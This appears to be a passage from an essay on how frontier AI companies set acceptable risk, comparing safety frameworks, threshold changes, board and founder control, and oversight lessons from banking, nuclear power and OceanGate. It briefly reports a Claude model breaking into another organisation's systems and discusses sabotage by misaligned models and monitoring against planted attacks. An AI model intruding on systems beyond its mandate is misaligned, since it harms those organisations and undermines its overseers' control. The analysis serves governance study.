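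Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, the 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and the delay to the next model by two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85.

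Anthropic waits 14 days on its own and says it would accept 60 to 90 if everyone had to. If it is sincere, competition shortens its wait by at least three quarters. Competition can't be the whole explanation, since Amodei also rejects a pause partly because he believes Anthropic can build AI safely. If he is mistaken, no agreement would correct that belief. The 14-day wait also didn't cost Anthropic much, as Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

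### Comparing founders with hired managers

The best available comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's index, whose summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The institute did not sort the companies by who runs them, so the table below adds that information.

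| Developer | Score | Who ran it | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Founder CEO | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Founder CEO | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Its founder, under a professional CEO at Alphabet | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Founder CEO | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | A member of the founding team | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | A co-founder of the parent company | No |
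| xAI | 0.65 | Founder CEO | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Founder CEO | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Founder CEO | No |

Only Google DeepMind answered to a professional CEO, and a founder still ran the unit when the institute collected its evidence. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, against an average of 1.18 for the other eight companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher, and comparing one company with eight can't show much about hired managers. Founder CEOs ran both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring company in the index, so having a founder in charge does not determine how careful a company is.

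Other differences could easily explain the scores. The companies work under American, Chinese and European law. Google can pay for safety research out of its advertising profits, while a start-up has to raise the money. The four companies that did not answer the survey also have the four lowest scores, which may reflect poor disclosure as well as weak precautions. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. Its grades cover companies' precautions, not how dangerous their models are, so a company could lead the index while building the riskiest systems.

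Changes over time are a little more informative. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, each under the same founder. A founder's personality and a race shared by all the companies change little in half a year, so something else must have changed these two rankings. In xAI's case, part of the reason may be that, for the first time, it did not answer the survey.

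### What would tell the explanations apart

If companies cut corners because rivals are close behind, as in the race model, a company that gets further ahead should take more care, for example by testing each new model for longer before using it. Researchers could check this by comparing how long each developer waits with how far ahead of its rivals it was at the time. If founders stay in a hurry even with a comfortable lead, while hired managers with similar leads slow down, competition does not fully explain the risk. Leads are short, so the comparison would need several years of releases.

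Google DeepMind provides another test, because Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August while the race continued. If the unit's precautions change and those at OpenAI and Anthropic do not, the leader probably made a difference. The test is weak, since Pichai oversaw both leaders and a company may change for many reasons.

A law that bound every company would be the most useful test, because it would change the race and leave the founders in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. If competition was the main thing keeping the founders from being careful, their companies should become more careful once rivals can no longer overtake them by being careless. A founder who asked for such a law and then lobbied for exemptions or a shorter wait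 before release would show an appetite for risk that competition could no longer explain.

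## How AI companies decide what risk is acceptable

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. If so, the company's last safeguard is what its leaders believe. Safety frameworks turn such beliefs into rules that staff can follow and outsiders can check. They still leave room for overconfidence, because leaders choose the thresholds, estimate whether a model has crossed them, decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and may relax the rules if rivals go ahead.

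### What the companies promise

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing the idea behind such policies with METR in 2023. The idea was that a company would have a strong reason to get precautions ready in time if it had said that a model with certain abilities was unsafe without them. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and 11 other companies later published their own.

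| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research |
| What follows | Safeguards and a published risk analysis | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | A written case that the risk is acceptable |
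| Highest acceptable chance of disaster | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it sets no limit on the probability of such harm, so a leader who would tolerate a 1% chance and one who would refuse 0.01% could both follow it faithfully.

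Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on each risk report and then tell the board. They also propose changes to the policy for the board to approve. Amodei therefore helps write the rules and helps judge whether the company meets them.

xAI's August 2025 policy was one of the thinner ones, but it did set numerical limits. It allowed xAI to release a model that answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits are easy to check but are a poor guide to harm. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, someone who tries 14 wordings of a forbidden question has about an even chance of getting an answer.

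### Choosing and moving the thresholds

A framework can't protect against a danger it leaves out. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to hacking without giving a reason. Hacking had never been a full category, only one that Anthropic was assessing. But a Claude model had broken into another organisation's systems that January, in the incident Anthropic did not discover until August. The July version of the policy still has no threshold for hacking.

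Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind, which had similar models and evidence, reached the opposite conclusion and added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Leaders can also move a threshold just as their models approach it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in its new policy and kept only a much higher one.

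Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not use the change to avoid the analysis. The company may have been right that the old threshold was in the wrong place. But a threshold is supposed to restrain a leader who feels sure the next model is fine, and it can't do that if the same leader can propose a higher one when the model gets close to the limit.

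### Judging whether a model has crossed the line

The threshold Anthropic kept concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

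*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. Anthropic's public report said only that the factor was below 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR considered it plausible that it had. With a result this close, leaders who expect good news can conclude that they are below the threshold without distorting the evidence.

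Anthropic has since reached the other conclusion. On November 10 it told investors, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. The day before, it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Including expected progress is sensible, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check the decision without the company's forecasts, and METR says it couldn't share some of them because of Anthropic's redactions.

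Williams and Freund describe an argument that strict rules can bias a company's risk estimates. If crossing a threshold means a very expensive safeguard or a halt, the company has a reason to find that it hasn't crossed it. Anthropic gave this as one reason for loosening its policy, and its admission in November fits the argument, because by then the admission had milder consequences for the company. The need to warn investors may explain the admission just as well, since shareholders can sue over an omission. If the argument is right, softer rules lead to more honest estimates, but the company then does less about the risks it finds.

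Who makes the estimates also matters. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Financial Times claim that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### How much proof is enough

Tests often can't settle whether a model is dangerous, so the outcome depends on whether its safety or its danger has to be shown. Anthropic (2026) gave biology as an example when it announced the February policy. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended.

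Anthropic says it adopted the stricter safeguards in such cases. OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Within two weeks, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and tighter security for the company's research. The monitoring used about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's caution proved justified, because by September 1 the company had enough evidence to say that Astra did meet the threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected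 systems without a person guiding each step.

Requiring a company to show that its model is safe helps less if the leader who judges the evidence is overconfident. Suppose the company must add safeguards unless the chance that the model is dangerous is below 5%, and a test gives a worrying result that is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If both follow the rule and interpret the test correctly, a leader who put the chance at 20% before the test will now put it at about 33% and add the safeguards, while one who started at 2% will put it at about 4% and go ahead without them.

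Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model only if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The current policy instead recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely when their models cross a threshold. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for two of its four thresholds, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned models, but does not guarantee that it will.

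OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision set a stronger standard for sufficiently minimising a risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that they work. It argued that without a required level of confidence, the framework isn't much of a commitment.

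### When rivals go ahead

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that in the 2026 version, Anthropic promises modest safeguards and will strengthen them in certain circumstances, whereas it used to promise strong ones and reserve the right to weaken them.

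| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

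None of these promises requires a delay in the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. The second promise no longer applies if even one rival is careless.

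Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it has now delayed a model without being obliged to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but the company has not said what would satisfy it, so the decision depends entirely on its leaders' judgement.

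OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful, but they require OpenAI to compare its own safety with a rival's when the rival keeps some of the relevant information secret. Founders who started their companies because they distrusted the others are poorly placed to make that comparison fairly.

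Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because it makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. They later concluded that the change was probably better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have honoured. They still think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on what rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

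### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Area | Median score | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
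| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, so the field's newness doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries without waiting for scientific advances. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive in charge of risk, hardly any company had a management risk committee, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

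Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

The scores measure whether a company has written a promise down, so a careless company with a thorough document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. The new version might score better on reporting, because of its regular risk reports, and worse on commitments to pause.

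### Limits in other industries

In aviation, American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator's guideline is that core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. It also has a goal that a plant should raise nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1%, which is about a 1 in 2 million chance of death per year.

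Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out to about 1% a year, or roughly 20,000 times the limit for people living near a reactor. A company responsible for a twentieth of that risk would still be at 1,000 times the limit. The comparison depends on Hubinger's estimate, but if the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the company would still be at ten times the limit.

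The nuclear goal also shows how a regulator can set a limit without relying on what a company's leaders find tolerable, by allowing a small addition to the risks people already live with. A regulator could also ask the public directly. A good survey would ask what yearly chance of disaster people would accept in return for specific benefits, such as a cure for a common cancer ten years sooner. It would have to express small risks in familiar terms, because most people can't easily tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance.

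### The reply that nobody can estimate the risk

AI developers say they can't yet estimate probabilities well enough to use limits based on them. Anthropic originally designed its tests to leave a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next danger threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to predict how large the margin should be.

The risks of AI are harder to estimate than those of a nuclear plant. Nuclear engineers can build up an estimate from the failure rates of parts. If a pump fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup once in 100, both will fail about once in 100,000, provided the failures are independent. They sometimes aren't, as at Fukushima in 2011, when one tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators. But the engineers at least know what the parts are and have records of how often they break. AI developers have no comparable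 records, and one trick may get past several safeguards at once.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, trace part of the problem to an earlier stage. Established safety standards start with what a product is for and who will use it, and define risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. A general-purpose model has many uses, and what it can do depends on the instructions and tools users give it. Methods of anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer can therefore test whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, but can't reliably estimate how many deaths to expect as a result. This is why the frameworks set thresholds for abilities instead of harm.

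As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still sets a level through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't see what that level is. Engineers who are unsure how strong a bridge is build in a larger safety margin, whereas Anthropic dropped a fixed margin because it was uncertain. Leaders also give probabilities more readily in interviews than in their companies' documents, as Amodei did when he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

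Describing risk in words also hides disagreements. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would stop the catastrophic harm this could cause. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% would put the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail at 2%, while one who takes them to mean 1% and 70% would put it at 0.3%. Both could agree with the report's wording even though their estimates differ by a factor of nearly seven. The risk of an actual catastrophe would be lower than either estimate, because the model would also have to attempt the harm and be capable of it.

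A company could state its risk estimates as ranges instead of words. If its estimate is "between 0.01% and 2%", giving that range would show how little the company knows and act as a check on overprecision. It could also set firm limits on things it can count, such as how many planted attacks its monitoring may miss before it must stop using a model internally.

### What the law requires

Governments have mostly made developers write down their own limits. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that includes their criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they choose those criteria themselves.

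California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of casualties. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, which is about what OpenAI and Anthropic together take in every five minutes. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

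Both companies have responded by writing separate documents on legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that explains how its practices match the Californian and European rules, and said its Preparedness Framework goes further than either requires. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A regulator could remove that reason by setting the limits itself, as in aviation and nuclear power, or by deciding whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. In its policy, Anthropic recommends the second approach, with outside bodies judging the arguments of every frontier developer, including Anthropic.

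## Who can overrule or replace the founders

Until governments set limits on risk or judge developers' safety arguments, the people who can overrule a founder are mostly the company's own directors and shareholders. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but whether it does so in time depends on who chose the directors and what they are told. A dismissal can still fail if staff and investors want the founder back.

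### When the law strengthened boards

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act and new stock exchange rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, who have no close ties to management, and an audit committee made up only of independent directors. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, used the change to test whether stronger boards restrain overconfident chief executives.

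They measured overconfidence from stock options, as earlier studies had, using about 22,000 observations from 1992 to 2012, each for one company in one year. Before the reform, companies with more overconfident chief executives spent more on things like buildings and equipment. Afterwards, about three quarters of that difference disappeared. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the difference shrank by 63%.

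The companies also became less risky. Before the reform, overconfidence had made no clear difference to profits or to market value relative to assets. Afterwards, companies with overconfident chief executives did better on both, and their acquisitions turned out better too. The investments that boards stopped seem to have been mostly poor ones. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, found that the reform also reduced overconfident executives' extra risk of shareholder lawsuits.

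Technology shares had crashed shortly before the 2002 reform, which could also explain why overconfident chief executives cut back, since they had been investing the most. Banerjee and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had met the new requirements before the law existed. These companies went through the same crash, but their overconfident chief executives did not change in the same way. This is good evidence that the boards made the difference, though companies that chose independent directors early may also have had less waste to cut. Some of the improvement in profits may exist only in the accounts, because overconfident chief executives kept managing their reported earnings after the reform.

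The published version, *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015), counts the stock exchange rules as part of the reform. One of those rules requires a majority of independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, that it intends to use exemptions of this kind. Anthropic says in its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a controlled company too. Founders with most of the votes can therefore opt out of part of the reform that restrained overconfident chief executives elsewhere.

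The study also measured how well boards protected shareholders. A board that stops its chief executive from overpaying for a rival may still approve a product that endangers people outside the company.

### Risk officers with and without power

Directors meet only a few times a year, so many companies give an executive the job of challenging risky decisions. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the 74 largest listed American banks on their risk management, using details such as the financial expertise of the directors overseeing risk and how often they met. Banks that scored well in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that were about to collapse in value, and were less exposed to large losses in 2007 and 2008.

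Cautious banks may simply be more likely to hire strong risk officers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test by making banks with at least $10 billion in assets set up a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also appoint a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size limits with banks just below them. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

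Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, and attributed this to moral licensing. People may take less care when caution is someone else's job.

These findings can both be true, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of a bank's risk management, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had filled the posts that the law required. A bank that appoints a risk officer only to satisfy its supervisors may give that person no real power. The later study could also have missed a modest benefit, because it covered only 94 banks, few of them near the size limits.

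Outsiders therefore learn little from an AI company's announcement that it has a head of safety. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final judgement on risk with Amodei, so outsiders need to know what happens when the two disagree and whether Amodei alone can replace the officer.

### A board that never objected

OceanGate, a small American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in its submersible, Titan. On June 18, 2023, Titan's hull collapsed more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who was piloting it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the disaster preventable. According to the report, financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence in Titan's design led Rush to keep diving despite warning signs.

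Unlike the founder in the opening section, who goes ahead because most of the loss falls on other people, Rush risked his own life on every dive he piloted. A larger personal stake would not have made him more careful, so someone else needed the power to stop him.

People did try to stop Rush. During a test dive in 2019, an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking from Titan's first hull and warned Rush that it could fail. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, and an inspection then found a large crack. Rush fired him. According to the engineer, Rush said that two directors wanted someone to take responsibility for the hull, and that it wasn't going to be Rush. OceanGate built a second hull, and in 2022 its sensors recorded a clear change after one dive, but the company never analysed the data properly. For the 2023 season, Rush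 left the post of director of engineering empty, so nobody held the position that the engineer had used to stop the 2019 expedition.

OceanGate had safety rules on paper. Its manual called for a director of safety, but no former employee the investigators interviewed could say who that was. Three "strikes" were supposed to cancel a dive, but the investigators found no record of a dive ever being cancelled under this rule. Staff also gave each dive a risk score out of 100. The last dive scored 35, about average for the Titanic expeditions, and the investigators found nothing to explain whether 35 was high or low. AI companies' safety frameworks are far more detailed, but they have the same weakness if nobody can say what score would make the company stop.

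OceanGate's board had six members and met regularly, but Rush controlled what information reached it. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral whom Rush had recruited, told investigators that Rush used the meetings to tell members what the company was going to do. The admiral, who still considered Rush a hero, couldn't recall any director ever disagreeing. OceanGate had advertised the admiral's regulatory expertise, although he said he had repeatedly told Rush that he had none.

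OceanGate was nearly out of money and had three engineers left by 2023, so it differs from a large AI developer in most respects. The investigators also knew the outcome, which makes the ignored warnings look more obvious than they did at the time. But a board at any company will tend to share a founder's confidence if it hears about problems only from the founder.

Reporting lines can greatly affect how many serious warnings reach the board. In a made-up example, a founder honestly considers most warnings minor and passes on 40% of the serious ones, while a safety officer would pass on 80%. If the officer reports only to the founder, the board learns of 32% of serious warnings. If the officer and the founder report to the board independently, it learns of 88%.

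The board may also need to pay for the information itself. Goel and Thakor's model of promotion, in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, predicts that overconfident chief executives spend too little on producing information, because they already feel sure and see little point in another test.

### Five days in November

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. On November 17, they fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chair, and he resigned from the company. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

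Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks failed, and late on Sunday the board named a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman jobs. On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed it.

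By late Tuesday Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review later traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The law firm that carried out the review also found that the board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

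So this was not a failed attempt by a board to stop a dangerous model, although it is sometimes described that way. It does show that a board's legal power to dismiss a founder may mean little in practice. An AI company's value depends heavily on its researchers, who can leave within days. If nine in ten had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled very little.

The board's vague explanation weakened its position. According to Fortune (2026), former directors later testified that Altman had misled them, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ended in May 2026. Specific examples on the first day might not have changed many minds, but they would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

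### Who holds the power now

| Company | Who holds the votes | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has special control rights and 26% of the shares | The foundation | The board | Altman or a delegate, and the foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Seven founders have 50.1% of general votes | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The board | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
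| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk has over 82% | Musk | A board that Musk elects | Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg has about 61% | Zuckerberg | A board that Zuckerberg elects | Executives who answer to Zuckerberg |
| Google (Alphabet) | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half | Mostly Page and Brin | The board | An internal body, under Pichai |

At SpaceX and Meta, Musk and Zuckerberg control the election of the directors who could dismiss them. They do this through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, usually ten each. Google's founders keep about half the votes but hired a professional CEO, Pichai, whom they could overrule if they thought him reckless or too timid.

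OpenAI's structure gives outsiders the clearest power to stop a release. The company agreed with California's attorney general that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But as of May 2026, the foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the board of the company they oversee.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The founders control most other shareholder votes through a single special share. Any four of the seven founders decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't agree, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg,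 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. The philosopher Kingston dated the majority to April 14, 2026, when Anthropic announced a new director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by early October the trust's directors held only three of the six filled seats. Anthropic's rules let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties, so a board split three to three could not have dismissed him unless some other rule barred him from voting on his own dismissal. Anthropic has since changed its share structure for the stock market, but an empty seat could have the same effect again unless the company has also dropped the tie-break rule.

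The table also doesn't show who makes urgent decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees could replace the directors, and the directors could replace Amodei, but that would take longer than releasing a model.

### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

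Defenders of these arrangements say that somebody has to be able to turn down money. Investors with many companies in their portfolios gain from bold bets and bear little of the harm. Ordinary shareholders could vote out a chief executive who kept delaying models, but not a founder with a secure majority of votes. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who had advised Anthropic on its trust, presented it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as an innovative way to get AI developed responsibly, by giving experts in AI and ethics the power to elect most of the board.

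Anthropic's founders have also weakened their financial motive. Together they own about a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they keep the pledge, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of general votes. They would then gain less from a reckless release, but also lose less if the share price fell.

Shareholders don't seem to suffer from founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But companies strong enough to insist on unequal votes may have been better companies to begin with, and the returns don't include harm to outsiders.

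Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue against "mission guardians", people who can override investors in the name of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept authority over the brand's social mission, and it later fought Unilever in court. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI could suffer a similar breakdown.

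Their central complaint is that nothing in company law holds these guardians to account. They wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that OpenAI's directors must ignore investors on safety and security, and may put the mission ahead of profit on everything else. A director who is stubborn, mistaken or protecting a friend can always say the mission required the decision. They think such a breakdown is much less likely at Anthropic. When Anthropic created its trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

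Their argument is strong if the aim is to protect investors. But investors know about the guardians before they buy and can offer less for the shares. People who own no shares and would be harmed by an accident have no such protection, and making directors answer to investors wouldn't give them any.

The people affected by Anthropic's decisions can't hold its directors or trustees to account. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider people "materially affected" by what the company does, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check when shareholders could override it. Frazier called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character. OpenAI's foundation is somewhat more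 accountable, because the California attorney general can hold it to a published agreement.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, said that Anthropic's mission needs mechanisms to uphold it. Publishing the trust agreement would be an easy first step. The trustees could also report each year on whether they had considered replacing a director over safety, and a state attorney general could be given the power to enforce the trust's purpose. None of these changes would give investors more control.

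### Checks from outside

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose argument about altruists and risk was discussed earlier, to its board and its safety committee. He also attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

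Christiano's estimate covers the whole industry and a somewhat wider disaster than the 10% risk that Altman calls unacceptable, so their positions don't strictly conflict. But the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases now includes someone who thinks the danger is severe and close. If Altman is too optimistic, a colleague with a higher estimate is a useful check. The committee should publicly explain its decision when it lets a major model through, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether Christiano was satisfied or outvoted.

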